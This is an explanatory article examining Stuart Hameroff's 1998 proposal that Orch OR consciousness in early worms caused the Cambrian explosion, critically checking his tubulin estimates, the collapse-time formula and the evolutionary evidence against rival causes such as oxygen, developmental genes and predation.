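# Stuart Hameroff's hypothesis that consciousness caused the Cambrian explosion

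## What did Hameroff claim in 1998?

About 540 million years ago, most of the major groups of animals appeared in the fossil record within a geologically short time. Biologists call this the Cambrian explosion and have proposed many causes, including a rise in oxygen and the arrival of predators. In 1998 Stuart Hameroff suggested that some small animals of the period were the first conscious beings on Earth, and that their consciousness set off the explosion.

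Hameroff is an anesthesiologist who spent his career at the University of Arizona, where he co-founded the Center for Consciousness Studies. With the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, he developed Orch OR ("orchestrated objective reduction"), a theory that locates consciousness in quantum events inside nerve cells. He published the Cambrian proposal as a chapter, *Did Consciousness Cause the Cambrian Evolutionary Explosion?*, in *Toward a Science of Consciousness II* (MIT Press), a conference volume he co-edited. He dated the origin of consciousness by asking when animals first had as much of the right protein as Orch OR requires, so most of the argument depends on that theory.

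### The Cambrian explosion and microtubules

Almost all the animal phyla, the major lineages with their own basic body plans, date from the Cambrian explosion, as Trestman writes in *The Cambrian Explosion and the Origins of Embodied Cognition*. Skeletons, jointed limbs, eyes and brains appeared in the same event. Life was by then more than three billion years old and had been single-celled for most of that time. Hameroff said the explosion lasted about ten million years, and he wanted to explain why so much happened so fast after so long.

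His explanation starts with microtubules, which are hollow protein cylinders 25 nanometres wide. A microtubule's wall usually consists of 13 columns of tubulin, a peanut-shaped protein 8 nanometres long. Animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms such as amoebas all have microtubules, which give their cells shape and serve as tracks for the motor proteins that carry cargo. When a cell divides, microtubules form the spindle that separates its chromosomes. Bundles of linked microtubules, called axonemes, form the core of the cilia and flagella with which many single cells swim.

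Nerve cells use microtubules in the same ways as other cells, but can keep them indefinitely. Most cells take their microtubules apart and rebuild them each time they divide, and neurons do not divide. In axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, microtubules run continuously in one direction. In dendrites, the branches that receive input, they are shorter, point both ways and form cross-linked networks. In *Consciousness in the universe*, a review of their theory, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) took this arrangement as a sign that dendritic microtubules process information. Cell biologists usually regard microtubules as scaffolding and transport, and think the computing happens at the membranes and synapses.

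Hameroff doubted the usual view because of how cells without synapses behave. *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, swims, avoids obstacles, and finds food and mates. Something inside the cell has to coordinate this, and Hameroff thought it was the microtubules. The idea goes back to the early 1970s, when he was a medical student working in a cancer laboratory. He recounts in *Orch OR*, a page on his university's website, that he became fascinated there by the apparently purposeful way spindles divide a cell. In the 1980s he described microtubules as molecular computers. Then someone asked him how any amount of computing would explain consciousness. He had no answer, and the questioner suggested he read a book by Penrose.

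### How Orch OR works

Penrose had argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do, and that the explanation must lie in a gap in physics. The gap concerns superposition, the quantum state in which a thing is in two or more arrangements at once. Small particles enter superpositions all the time, yet nobody sees a table in two places. In standard quantum theory, a measurement leaves just one of the arrangements, selected at random, but physicists still disagree about what a measurement is and whether this collapse is a physical event.

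Penrose's answer was objective reduction, or OR: a superposition collapses by itself once it involves enough mass for long enough. In general relativity a mass curves the space and time around it, so a mass in two places at once means two conflicting curvatures at once. Penrose held that this is unstable. The superposition lasts for a time of roughly

T ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational self-energy of the separated mass, which is the energy needed to move one copy of the mass away from the other against their mutual gravity. If E doubles, T halves. By Hameroff's figures a single superposed atom, left alone, would take about a million years to collapse, and a one-kilogram cat 10⁻³⁷ seconds. T is an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so individual collapses come earlier or later.

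Penrose had not identified a structure in the brain that could hold a large superposition, and Hameroff suggested microtubules. They published the combined theory in the mid-1990s. Hameroff's *Quantum computation in brain microtubules*, a Royal Society paper of August 1998, sets out the version current at the time of the Cambrian chapter.

In Hameroff's account, superposition begins in single tubulins. A tubulin can switch between slightly different shapes, and he proposed that electrons in small, oily pockets inside the protein control the switch. Anesthetic gases act in pockets of this kind, which is part of the idea's appeal to Hameroff, an anesthesiologist. If the electrons are in two states at once, so is the protein, with each atomic nucleus in two places about one nucleus-width apart. More and more tubulins join the superposition, and while it lasts they carry out a quantum computation.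 Hameroff identified this phase with the preconscious processing that precedes awareness.

The superposition then needs shielding, because contact with its surroundings normally destroys such a state almost at once. This process, called decoherence, is hard to avoid in warm, wet living cells. Hameroff's main proposal was that the protein actin forms a stiff gel around the microtubules, insulates them for a fraction of a second, and then dissolves to let signals in and out. This cycle could repeat about 40 times a second.

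One neuron does not hold enough tubulin for a conscious moment of ordinary length, so the superposition also has to spread to other neurons. Hameroff proposed that it spreads through gap junctions, which are channels that directly join two neighbouring cells. The cells are only 3.5 nanometres apart at a gap junction, compared with 30 to 50 at a chemical synapse, and he thought this was close enough for quantum states to tunnel across.

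Finally the system reaches the threshold T ≈ ħ/E and collapses everywhere at once, and this collapse is the conscious moment. Each tubulin settles into a definite state, and the resulting pattern influences the synapses and so the animal's behaviour. Hameroff gave the example of a diner choosing between shrimp, sushi and pasta. The three options coexist in superposition until the collapse, when the diner settles on sushi. "Orchestrated" refers to the other proteins attached to the microtubules, which on this account tune the superposition beforehand and so limit the possible outcomes.

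Hameroff took T, the length of a human conscious moment, from brain recordings and psychological experiments rather than deriving it from the theory. He used values between 25 and 500 milliseconds and calculated how much tubulin each would require, from about 20 billion tubulins for the shortest to one billion for the longest. The collapse rule was a conjecture, and in 2014 Hameroff and Penrose acknowledged that no experiment had yet been precise enough to show whether it holds.

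### Conscious and proto-conscious events

If objective reduction is real, it happens everywhere, in rocks and seawater as well as in brains. Anyone who equates consciousness with collapse therefore has to explain why a rock is not conscious, or accept that it is. Hameroff and Penrose addressed this by distinguishing orchestrated reductions from all others.

An unshielded superposition soon becomes entangled with the air, water or rock around it, which contributes far more displaced mass than the original system does. The combined system reaches the threshold very quickly, and the superposition collapses along with its surroundings in a way that is random for all practical purposes. Hameroff and Penrose called this a proto-conscious event and supposed that it carries some brief, raw experience but no information, meaning or thought. They set two further conditions for a fully conscious moment.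 The superposition must be organised so that it holds and processes information, and it must stay isolated until it reaches the threshold by itself.

Hameroff postulated that a collapse involves experience. He borrowed the idea from panpsychism, the view that experience is a basic feature of the physical world, and in particular from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought the universe consisted of momentary "occasions of experience". The formula for T does not require this postulate, and a physicist could reject it and still accept objective reduction.

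The Cambrian argument depends on this distinction. Proto-conscious events are as old as the universe, so they cannot explain why anything changed 540 million years ago. Orchestrated events require biological structures that evolved, so they must have started at some point.

### The argument of the chapter

Hameroff asked when in evolution consciousness began. Other writers had suggested dates ranging from the first single cells to the first humans who made tools or talked, and he chose a point in between.

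Hameroff's argument begins with a long period in which cells behaved purposefully without being conscious. He followed the biologist Lynn Margulis, who held that microtubules entered complex cells from spirochetes, corkscrew-shaped swimming bacteria that merged with other microbes. Margulis's similar account of mitochondria is now widely accepted, but the spirochete part never was. Hameroff needed only the premise that cells with microtubules existed long before animals did, which nobody disputes. For something like a billion years, such cells swam, hunted and responded to their surroundings. He considered this behaviour intelligent in a sense but not conscious, because a single cell has so little tubulin that it would have to keep a superposition intact for an implausibly long time.

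In Hameroff's account, multicellular animals then evolved nerve cells with large, lasting arrays of microtubules. Gap junctions, which only animals have, allowed many cells to pool their tubulin in one superposition. Because T ≈ ħ/E, a superposition with more mass needed to stay isolated for less time, and eventually that time became short enough for an animal to manage.

Hameroff proposed that small worms and urchin-like creatures of the early Cambrian were the first to get there, with nervous systems of a few hundred neurons. Their conscious moments would have been slow and simple, but he thought them useful enough to give their owners an advantage, and evolution accelerated. He drew five conclusions:

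1. Consciousness, once it existed, probably made evolution go faster.
2. Small worms, tiny urchins and similar animals became complex enough for primitive consciousness at the start of the Cambrian.
3. The biological features that mattered were microtubules and the structures cells build from them, such as cilia and axonemes, working cooperatively.
4. The amount and complexity of these structures in early Cambrian animals closely match what Orch OR requires.
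5. "Orch OR caused the Cambrian explosion."

The last of these is much stronger than the other four, which could all be true without it. Even if consciousness tends to speed up evolution and some Cambrian worms had it, the effect might have been small, or oxygen might have set off the explosion regardless. The worms would also have had to cross the threshold before the great diversification, not during it. Hameroff had a coincidence between two dates, one from the fossil record and one from a calculation. If both dates are right, the coincidence is a reason to look for a connection, but it is not nearly enough to show that consciousness caused the explosion.

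### How sure was he?

In 1996, Hameroff and Penrose had been far more cautious. They considered whether a nematode, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons, could have conscious moments under their rule, and thought it unlikely, "but not altogether impossible". In the 1998 chapter, Hameroff proposed that consciousness in worms of about this size caused the Cambrian explosion. He also conceded that consciousness in extinct animals seems impossible to verify, which fits awkwardly with the fifth conclusion.

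His Royal Society paper of the same year makes a milder claim. Hameroff listed the Cambrian idea last among twenty testable predictions of Orch OR, under the assumption that the onset of rudimentary consciousness "had significant impact on the rate of evolution". He predicted that fossils and comparisons with living species would show that early Cambrian organisms had microtubule systems of the necessary size and complexity, along with the means of isolating them, such as actin gels and gap junctions. Researchers could in principle check some of this, but a positive result would show only that the animals had the structures the theory requires, leaving open whether they were conscious.

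Penrose was not a co-author of the chapter. In its acknowledgments Hameroff thanked him and added that Penrose "doesn't necessarily endorse the newer proposals". The disclaimer seems to have been a general one and not aimed at the Cambrian claim, because Hameroff attached almost the same words to the Royal Society paper, which is mostly about quantum computing in the brain. Still, it means that Hameroff alone was making the causal claim in 1998.

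Penrose did co-author a weaker version of the claim, in a 2014 review with Hameroff. They wrote that animals with about 300 neurons at the start of the Cambrian had, in theory, enough microtubules to reach the threshold in under a minute, so Orch OR might be "just feasible" for them. On that basis, "one might speculate" that primitive consciousness precipitated the explosion. They placed genuine understanding, the ability that had led Penrose to the subject, at a much later stage of evolution. When they revisited the Cambrian prediction, one of the twenty, they said the level of consciousness in extinct creatures would be "almost impossible to determine".

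By then, new measurements on microtubules had also persuaded them that quantum states could survive in warm cells without actin gel, and that gap junctions might be unnecessary too. In 1998, Hameroff had listed both among the features that early Cambrian animals should turn out to have. If neither is needed, the case for dating consciousness to the Cambrian depends more on the quantity of tubulin.

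*Consciousness Came Before Life* (Hameroff, Bandyopadhyay and Lauretta, 2024) later proposed that consciousness preceded life and may have made life and evolution possible. Proto-conscious events could have occurred that early, since they need no biology. But if organised, meaningful experience also came before life, then Cambrian worms were not the first to have it.

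## Did early Cambrian animals have enough microtubules?

How much tubulin an animal needed for consciousness depends on how long it could keep that tubulin in superposition. The rule T ≈ ħ/E sets no minimum size, so by Hameroff's figures even a single tubulin would reach the threshold if nothing disturbed it for about 16 years. To date the first consciousness, he therefore had to choose a length for the conscious moment and calculate how much tubulin would collapse in that time. He then had to show that early Cambrian animals had this much and that earlier life did not.

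### From carbon nuclei to a billion tubulins

The difficult quantity is E, which depends on what is displaced and how far. Hameroff described three ways to treat a tubulin in superposition: the whole protein shifts from its copy by a tenth of its radius, each atomic nucleus separates completely from its copy, or each proton and neutron does. He used the separation of nuclei, which gave the largest energy.

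The distances are tiny. In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose treated the nuclei as carbon and set the displacement at 2.5 femtometres, or 2.5 millionths of a nanometre, which is roughly the width of the nucleus itself. They thought that an electron moving one nanometre inside the protein could push a nearby nucleus about this far. For one carbon nucleus the energy is

E ≈ Gm²/a

where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus and a is 2.5 femtometres. This comes to about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. A tubulin has the mass of roughly 9,000 carbon nuclei, so E for the whole protein is about 10⁻⁴³ joules. A collapse after half a second requires a total of 2×10⁻³⁴ joules, or about two billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose's own figure is one billion, which is good agreement for an estimate this rough.

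The energies they published fit less well. Hameroff gave about 10⁻²¹ electronvolts per tubulin, more than a thousand times what the carbon calculation gives. He put the total for a 25-millisecond event at about 10⁻¹⁰ electronvolts, and the 2014 review repeats that total, but a superposition with that energy would collapse in about seven microseconds. The tubulin counts do follow from the carbon calculation, so the error is probably in the quoted energies. If the quoted energy per tubulin were right instead, just over a million tubulins would be enough for a 500-millisecond moment, and an ordinary cell would have plenty.

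The value of E is also uncertain because the calculation treats each nucleus as a small, sharply located ball, whereas quantum mechanics spreads its position out. More spreading would lower E and raise the number of tubulins required. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledged that they did not know how much spreading to allow for, and they called their numbers "extremely rough".

### Why 500 milliseconds?

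The 500-millisecond figure comes from the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. In the 1970s, Libet studied patients who were awake during brain surgery, stimulating and recording from their brains while they reported what they felt and when. He concluded that the brain activity caused by a stimulus must continue for up to half a second before a person becomes conscious of it, although patients place the sensation much earlier. Hameroff took this half-second as the time the brain spends on a faint stimulus before the person is aware of it, and therefore as the time a superposition must last. His 25-millisecond figure corresponds to brain rhythms of 40 cycles a second.

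Both values describe large brains, and Hameroff had no comparable measurement for a worm. If worms have conscious moments, theirs could be much shorter or much longer. Half a second is a convenient benchmark that the theory does not require, so the theory does not rule out consciousness in an animal with fewer than 10⁹ tubulins.

The number of tubulins multiplied by the time in seconds is always about 5×10⁸ (one billion tubulins for 500 milliseconds, or 20 billion for 25 milliseconds), which makes it easy to compare organisms. The table uses Hameroff's 1998 estimate of 10⁷ tubulins per cell. *C. elegans* is a nematode about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons.

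| Organism | Tubulins in superposition | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium*, whole cell | 10⁷ | 50 seconds |
| *C. elegans*, a tenth of the tubulin in its neurons | 3×10⁸ | 1.7 seconds |
| *C. elegans*, a third of the tubulin in its neurons | 10⁹ | 500 milliseconds |
| Human, a tenth of the tubulin in 20,000 neurons | 2×10¹⁰ | 25 milliseconds |

For the human brain, Hameroff supposed that a tenth of each neuron's tubulin takes part. The worm needs a third of its tubulin for a half-second moment. With only a tenth, its moments would take 1.7 seconds, still about 30 times faster than *Paramecium* using all of its tubulin. On these numbers, there is a real gap between a single cell and a small nervous system, and the Cambrian argument depends on that gap.

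### Worms with a few hundred neurons

Hameroff's chapter lists small worms as the first of three candidates. Its count of 3×10⁹ for *C. elegans* comes from multiplying 302 neurons by 10⁷, an estimate for brain neurons that he also used for cells in general. A worm's neurons are much smaller than a mammal's, so the count needs checking.

*Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* (Hameroff and Penrose, 1996) gives dimensions that imply 125 tubulins per micrometre in each of a microtubule's 13 columns, or about 1,625 in all. At that density, 10⁷ tubulins make about six millimetres of microtubule. A worm neuron with a fibre half a millimetre long would need about 12 microtubules side by side along the whole fibre to contain that many.

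Some of the worm's neurons have more than that, including the six that sense gentle touch, which have around 50 microtubules in cross-section. Most of the others have far fewer, and their microtubules usually have 11 columns instead of 13. If the average neuron has five microtubules along half a millimetre of fibre, the whole nervous system contains about 1.2×10⁹ tubulins. Nearly all of them would have to join the superposition to produce a half-second moment. If a tenth took part, the moment would take about four seconds.

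This is still the best of the three candidates. The estimate differs from the figure Hameroff wanted by only a factor of a few, and E is uncertain by at least that much. But the estimate is based on a living species, because fossils of Cambrian worms do not preserve countable microtubules.

### Eye cups and two single-celled organisms

Hameroff's second candidate was the ciliated eye cup, a small light-sensing pit lined with cells that carry cilia. One of his twenty predictions was that cilia in the eye's rods and cones detect quantum information in light. Hameroff and Penrose still listed this prediction as untested in 2014.

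A typical swimming cilium has nine double microtubules around a central pair. One 10 micrometres long contains about 290,000 tubulins, so roughly 3,400 cilia would be needed to reach 10⁹ tubulins. An eye cup with a few dozen cells would need about a hundred cilia on each cell. Many of the best-known Cambrian eyes also belonged to arthropods, whose living relatives detect light mainly with microvilli, tiny folds of membrane supported by actin instead of microtubules.

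The same arithmetic causes a bigger problem with *Paramecium*, a single cell that swims with several thousand cilia of about this length. Those cilia alone must contain around 10⁹ tubulins, a hundred times the figure in the table. Hameroff explicitly included cilia and axonemes among the structures that mattered for consciousness. If they count, *Paramecium* has enough tubulin for a half-second moment, and the gap between it and the worm disappears.

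The third candidate was a pair of organisms with large bundles of microtubules, *Actinosphaerium* and the suctorians. *Actinosphaerium* is a round pond organism with long, stiff rays, each supported by a spiral bundle of microtubules. It is a heliozoan, a single cell with many nuclei, and is more closely related to brown algae than to any animal. Hameroff's chapter mistakenly calls it an echinoderm, like sea urchins and starfish. Suctorians, which catch other microbes with hollow tentacles, are also single-celled, though the chapter describes them as multicellular. They belong to the ciliates, the same phylum as *Paramecium*, Hameroff's example of a creature that behaves cleverly without being conscious.

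The tubulin count for suctorians is also too high. The chapter gives a count of 10⁹ tubulins for a tentacle with 150 microtubules, each 500 micrometres long. At 1,625 tubulins per micrometre of microtubule, the tentacle would contain about 1.2×10⁸, so reaching the stated number would take about eight tentacles. One tentacle would need about four seconds to reach the threshold.

Hameroff was probably right that a whole *Actinosphaerium* has over 10⁹ tubulins, although it is not an animal. A large ray might be 300 micrometres long with 500 microtubules at its base. If they all ran to the tip, the ray would contain 2.4×10⁸ tubulins. But the ray tapers because many of the microtubules stop partway, and an even taper would halve the count to about 1.2×10⁸. Eight or nine rays of this size would be enough for a half-second moment, and a large specimen has many more.

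The classification errors matter because the threshold was supposed to explain why consciousness could not appear before animals with many connected nerve cells. If a single-celled organism can have 10⁹ tubulins, the threshold could be met without such animals. Nobody knows whether heliozoans with such large bundles lived before the Cambrian, but the calculation does not rule out cells of this kind hundreds of millions of years earlier. The date of 540 million years ago therefore no longer follows from the amount of tubulin.

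Hameroff could correctly answer that his theory requires tubulin to be organised and isolated as well as plentiful. But he would then need evidence that early worms isolated their microtubules better than single cells did. Whether any organism can sustain a superposition for so long is a separate dispute. Two of the organisms he cited to support a close match between Cambrian animals and Orch OR were not animals.

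### How the estimates changed

The estimated number of tubulins in a neuron has also changed. Hameroff and Penrose used 10⁷ in the 1990s and 10⁹ in their 2014 review. The 1998 Royal Society paper is not quite consistent, since Hameroff estimated that the human brain has 10¹⁹ tubulins and 10¹¹ neurons, or 10⁸ tubulins per neuron.

This hundredfold increase did not change the result for the human brain. In 1998 Hameroff assumed that 10% of each neuron's tubulin took part, and concluded that a 25-millisecond moment required about 20,000 neurons. In 2014 the assumed share was 0.1%, and the result was again 20,000. That number suited the hypothesis because several neuroscientists had estimated that groups of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 neurons work together in cognition. But neither percentage came from a measurement, and it is hard to count the agreement as evidence when a hundredfold change in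 one input was offset by a change in another.

The increase makes a large difference to the Cambrian argument. A neuron with 10⁹ tubulins has enough for a half-second moment by itself, so an animal with a single nerve cell could qualify as conscious. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans* would together reach the threshold in under two milliseconds, which is shorter than the human moments in the table.

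The higher figure may be reasonable for a large mammalian neuron with long, branching dendrites, but it cannot be right for a nematode. A billion tubulins make about 60 centimetres of microtubule. To fit that into a fibre half a millimetre long, a worm would need about 1,200 microtubules side by side. The bundle would be nearly a micrometre thick, several times thicker than most of the worm's nerve fibres.

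The choice of numbers also affects how well the theory can answer its critics. The researcher Danko Georgiev objected to Orch OR because there are "not enough tubulins", as Hameroff and Penrose summarized his argument. They replied that the number of neurons required depends on how many tubulins each one has and what percentage take part. They argued that the percentage might be very small, since only a tiny fraction of a superconductor's components are in quantum states. The microtubule arrangement they thought best for quantum computing might also be rare and spread over many neurons. Alternatively, a revised version of the theory with much shorter superpositions might involve far more tubulin, up to 10¹⁸ tubulins in a billion neurons.

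The reply to Georgiev is adequate for human consciousness, because the human brain has far more tubulin than it needs. Even at 10⁷ tubulins per neuron, a 25-millisecond conscious moment uses about one part in 50 million of the total. A worm has so much less tubulin that, if each neuron has 10⁷ and only 0.1% take part, the superposition contains three million tubulins and has to last almost three minutes. The reply is therefore hard to reconcile with worms being conscious, unless each worm neuron has about 10⁹ tubulins, which would not fit inside it.

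### A threshold of less than a minute

When Hameroff made his prediction about early Cambrian organisms in 1998, he gave no time limit for reaching the threshold. He and Penrose added the limit of less than a minute when they restated the prediction in 2014.

The revised limit of one minute is very generous, since it requires only about eight million tubulins, fewer than Hameroff's own 1998 estimate for a typical cell. *Paramecium* meets the limit, at 50 seconds, even on the low count that leaves out most of its cilia. In 1996 Hameroff and Penrose had judged consciousness in *Paramecium* unlikely. In 2014 they wrote that microtubules appeared in complex cells 1.3 billion years ago. If those cells had an ordinary amount of tubulin, they met the limit more than 700 million years before the Cambrian explosion.

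Hameroff and Penrose noted in passing that E should grow with the square of the mass, rather than in proportion to it, if the displacement is entirely coherent. This would restore the gap. If 10⁹ tubulins still take 500 milliseconds, a cell with 10⁷ would need about 83 minutes, far longer than the worm. That would help with the dating, although *Actinosphaerium* and a properly counted *Paramecium* would still qualify. But the square rule does not match the carbon calculation, in which each nucleus contributes its own share of energy, and Hameroff and Penrose kept using the proportional rule for their tubulin counts.

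Taking longer to reach the threshold also makes consciousness less useful. Hameroff and Penrose expected moments with a small E and a long T to be dull and "out of step with real world activities". An animal that took most of a minute to reach each conscious moment would have trouble using consciousness to catch food or escape a predator.

As evidence for the prediction, they pointed out that living organisms resembling early Cambrian creatures, such as nematodes and *Actinosphaerium*, have more than 10⁹ tubulins.

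## Could consciousness have set off the Cambrian explosion?

If some early Cambrian worms had enough tubulin and kept it isolated for long enough, they were conscious according to Orch OR. But their consciousness need not have affected how animals evolved. It could have resulted from the explosion, once large brains existed, or appeared at about the same time for unrelated reasons. To show that consciousness caused the explosion, Hameroff had to show that it helped animals survive in a way that natural selection could turn into new kinds of body.

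### How consciousness might speed up evolution

Hameroff thought conscious animals would be better at hunting and escaping because their choices would be hard to predict. In Orch OR, the outcome of a conscious collapse is not fixed beforehand, and Penrose thought no computation could reproduce it. Hameroff also thought that felt pain and pleasure motivate an animal better than unfelt signals do, so an animal that suffers when injured and enjoys eating would try harder to stay safe and find food.

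Behaviour could then steer evolution without Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. If some worms start burrowing to avoid predators, offspring that happen to be born with stronger muscles do better than the rest, so natural selection favours bodies suited to burrowing, even though no worm inherits the muscle its parents built up by digging. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin described a similar mechanism in 1896, and biologists broadly accept that behaviour can redirect selection like this. Unconscious behaviour can do so equally well, however, so the mechanism supports Hameroff's hypothesis only if consciousness changed what animals did.

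Unpredictability is a weak reason to think that consciousness set off the Cambrian explosion. The bacterium *E. coli* has neither neurons nor microtubules, yet it tumbles between straight runs and sets off in a random new direction. Prey only has to surprise its predator, and ordinary molecular noise can achieve that. Wiest and Puniani (2025) argue in *Conscious active inference II* that standard models of the neuron do not account for all the randomness observed in living brains. Even if microtubules supply the rest, a predator could not tell whether a swerve came from consciousness or from noise.

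The claim about pain and pleasure is harder to assess. People with a completely severed spinal cord can still pull a leg away from a harmful stimulus that they do not feel, so avoiding harm does not always require pain. Learning to avoid harm might not require pain either, because a chemical signal released after an injury could weaken the neural connections that led to the injury. Hameroff needed a reason to think that the feeling itself affects behavior.

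The neuroscientist Michael Wiest has tried to provide one in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), which compares a brain made of classical parts to a tornado. The movements of the air molecules explain everything a tornado does, and the tornado as a whole adds nothing. Likewise, if each neuron responds only to its immediate surroundings, a conscious state spread over many neurons has no effects of its own, so natural selection cannot favour it. An entangled quantum state does not break down into separate parts in this way. Wiest argues that if a conscious moment is such a state, the whole state can affect behaviour, and evolution can improve it.

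But Wiest assumes that conscious states have effects because they are conscious, which is the point in dispute. He also rules out any interaction between a state's mental property and its physical properties, and he mostly writes as if the physical properties cause the effects. On that version, a worm avoids injury because of the physical state of its microtubules, and the pain always accompanies that state. This is weaker than Hameroff's claim that the pain motivates the worm. In *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) say that Wiest's proposal arguably strengthens Orch OR's account of causation but "still relies on substantial metaphysical postulates" and leaves the felt quality of emotion largely unexplained. The Cambrian argument most needs an explanation of that felt quality.

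### The first conscious moments were slow

The timing of conscious moments is also a problem within the theory. Hameroff and Penrose called the earliest ones "exceedingly slow and simple" and suggested that they precipitated the explosion. Yet they expected slow moments to be out of step with events, and a worm's could have taken most of a minute. A living nematode backs away from a touch on the head within about a second, so the animals supposed to benefit first from unpredictable escapes would have been too slow to make them consciously.

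Slow choices could still be useful. Nematodes alternate between roaming and staying put to feed, often for minutes at a time, and one conscious decision a minute could in principle affect when they switch. Wiest and Puniani also quote a suggestion that slower cycles of perception let an animal compare several plans against the same picture of the world. But those cycles last only a few hundred milliseconds in humans, and a worm with 300 neurons seems unlikely to compare plans at all.

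Orch OR contains a possible way around the delay. Penrose tentatively suggested that some effects of entanglement run backward in time, and Hameroff and Penrose thought these might extend over the whole duration of a superposition. A worm's conscious moment might then influence movements that began before the moment was complete. But they accepted that entanglement alone cannot send ordinary information into the past, and they did not work out how an animal would use it to dodge a predator. The version of the theory with much shorter superpositions does not help a worm either, because that version requires about a billion neurons.

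The theory also contains a rival explanation, unconscious quantum computing. Hameroff and Penrose supposed that microtubules did useful quantum computing before any organism could keep a superposition isolated until it reached the threshold, and that this unconscious processing probably still occurs throughout biology. They also placed genuine understanding much later than the Cambrian, so the first conscious worms would have been little more intelligent than unconscious competitors that could already do quantum computing. The conscious worms would have gained an occasional dull experience, and it is hard to see how that could have transformed animal life.

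### When did animals diversify?

Hameroff put the length of the explosion at ten million years. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* gives 20 to 25 million years for the sudden appearance of diverse animals in the fossil record, which is still fast but less startling. It also warns against confusing this appearance with the origin of animals, which came earlier.

Researchers disagree about how much earlier. In 1996, two years before Hameroff's chapter appeared, Gregory Wray and colleagues compared the genes of living animals and estimated that major animal lineages had separated about a billion years ago. Such estimates rely on a molecular clock. Researchers count the genetic differences between groups and use fossils of known age to work out how quickly those differences build up. They also have to assume a maximum age for the group, a time before which it did not exist,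 and that assumption can largely determine the estimate.

Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026) tested one such assumption in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*. Some researchers had argued that animals, or at least the more complex ones, did not yet exist when China's Weng'an deposit formed about 590 million years ago, because its well-preserved fossils include no definite animals. The team studied a similar deposit in Mongolia from between 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed elsewhere. It also contains no definite animals, so their absence at Weng'an is poor evidence that they had not evolved. When older deposits are used to set the maximum age, the molecular clock gives an origin for animals of about 800 to 700 million years ago.

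Hameroff's argument can still hold if the animal lineages separated long before the Cambrian explosion, because he wanted to explain the later burst of new body forms. The ancestors of insects and vertebrates could have remained small, soft and similar for a long time after they separated.

The age of nervous systems is more of a problem. Jellyfish and worms both have nerve cells, so their common ancestor probably did too. One molecular clock estimate by Lole Durbin and colleagues puts that ancestor at about 730 million years ago, 190 million years before the Cambrian explosion. Nobody knows how many neurons such early animals had, but Hameroff required only a few hundred for consciousness, and a living hydra, a tiny relative of jellyfish, has several thousand. The oldest definite animal fossils are 574 million years old. The earliest evidence of bilaterians, the large group that includes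 worms, insects and vertebrates, is about 555 to 560 million years old and includes trails left by a small creature called *Ikaria*. If small bilaterians could be conscious, consciousness may have existed for at least 15 million years before the Cambrian explosion.

All these fossils come from the Ediacaran, the period from about 635 to 539 million years ago, just before the Cambrian. In *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how quickly 203 proteins and 2,232 physical traits changed along the branches of the animal family tree, to find out whether evolution sped up then or later. Proteins changed fastest in the middle of the Ediacaran, and physical traits changed fastest around its end and the very start of the Cambrian. At the peak, rates were typically about ten times the background level.

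They concluded that there was no specifically Cambrian explosion in the rate of evolution. They argued that the new features of animals mostly evolved earlier and made possible the burst of diversity and new ways of life in the Cambrian. The result for physical traits held up on three different timescales. The youngest, based on work by Graham Budd and Richard Mann, fits Hameroff's hypothesis best because it puts the origin of bilaterians at about 545 million years ago, but on all three the rates began to rise before the Cambrian.

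Hameroff could respond by moving the first consciousness back into the Ediacaran, since his tubulin calculation is loose enough to allow it. But his original argument relied on the calculated date matching that of the explosion, and a calculation that can match either period is not much evidence of a connection between consciousness and the explosion.

### Other explanations

*Exploring the Causes of the Cambrian Explosion* sorts the proposed causes into changes in the environment and changes within organisms, and describes the question as unresolved. Several causes may have acted together, with some making the explosion possible and others starting it.

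Oxygen is the best-known environmental candidate, because large, active animals need a lot of it. *Nonlinear thinking in ecology and evolution* describes one version, in which erosion on land washed phosphate, calcium and other nutrients into the sea, and algae and cyanobacteria multiplied and released more oxygen. The same minerals could have gone into shells and skeletons, which would help explain why several lineages developed hard parts at around the same time. Ancient rocks contain chemical evidence of the erosion and of changes in seawater, but they do not show a simple rise in oxygen. *Low oxygen but dynamic marine redox conditions permitted the Cambrian Radiation* reports that it is unclear whether oxygen increased steadily between the Ediacaran and the Cambrian.

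Another explanation involves the genes that control how an embryo develops. Flies and mice lay out their bodies with many of the same genes, so their common ancestor must have had versions of them. Changes in how such genes are switched on and off can alter a whole body plan. Guo and colleagues found that the evolution of traits related to development and reproduction sped up earliest, which fits this explanation. Because of that early start, these genes are more likely to have made the explosion possible than to have triggered it.

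Predation could have been the trigger. *The social origins of consciousness* outlines the usual account, in which muscles allowed faster movement, neurons coordinated the muscles, and eyes let animals find prey at a distance. Prey evolved shells and burrowing, and arthropods evolved hard mouthparts and grasping limbs. Fossils preserve many of these features. Some tube-shaped shells from the end of the Ediacaran have small round holes that predators seem to have made, so predation seems to have begun early enough to be a cause.

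The zoologist Andrew Parker argued that vision played the main role in the explosion, because once some animals could see, every other animal had to adapt to being visible. Trilobites, among the first animals with well-preserved eyes, support the idea that vision mattered. But they appear in the fossil record about 521 million years ago, well after the explosion began, so good eyesight probably intensified an arms race that was already under way.

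The nervous system is a less promising candidate. Guo and colleagues examined the proposal that better senses and brains helped drive diversification in a Cambrian "information revolution". They judged the pattern for nervous-system traits perhaps the least compatible with the fossil evidence. The fastest changes fell on a few short branches of the evolutionary tree, where estimates are least certain, and the paper dates the peak differently in different passages, from the middle Ediacaran to the early Cambrian. This does not rule out a role for minds, but it does not support the idea that nervous systems changed first and drove changes in the rest of the body.

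### Minds without quantum physics

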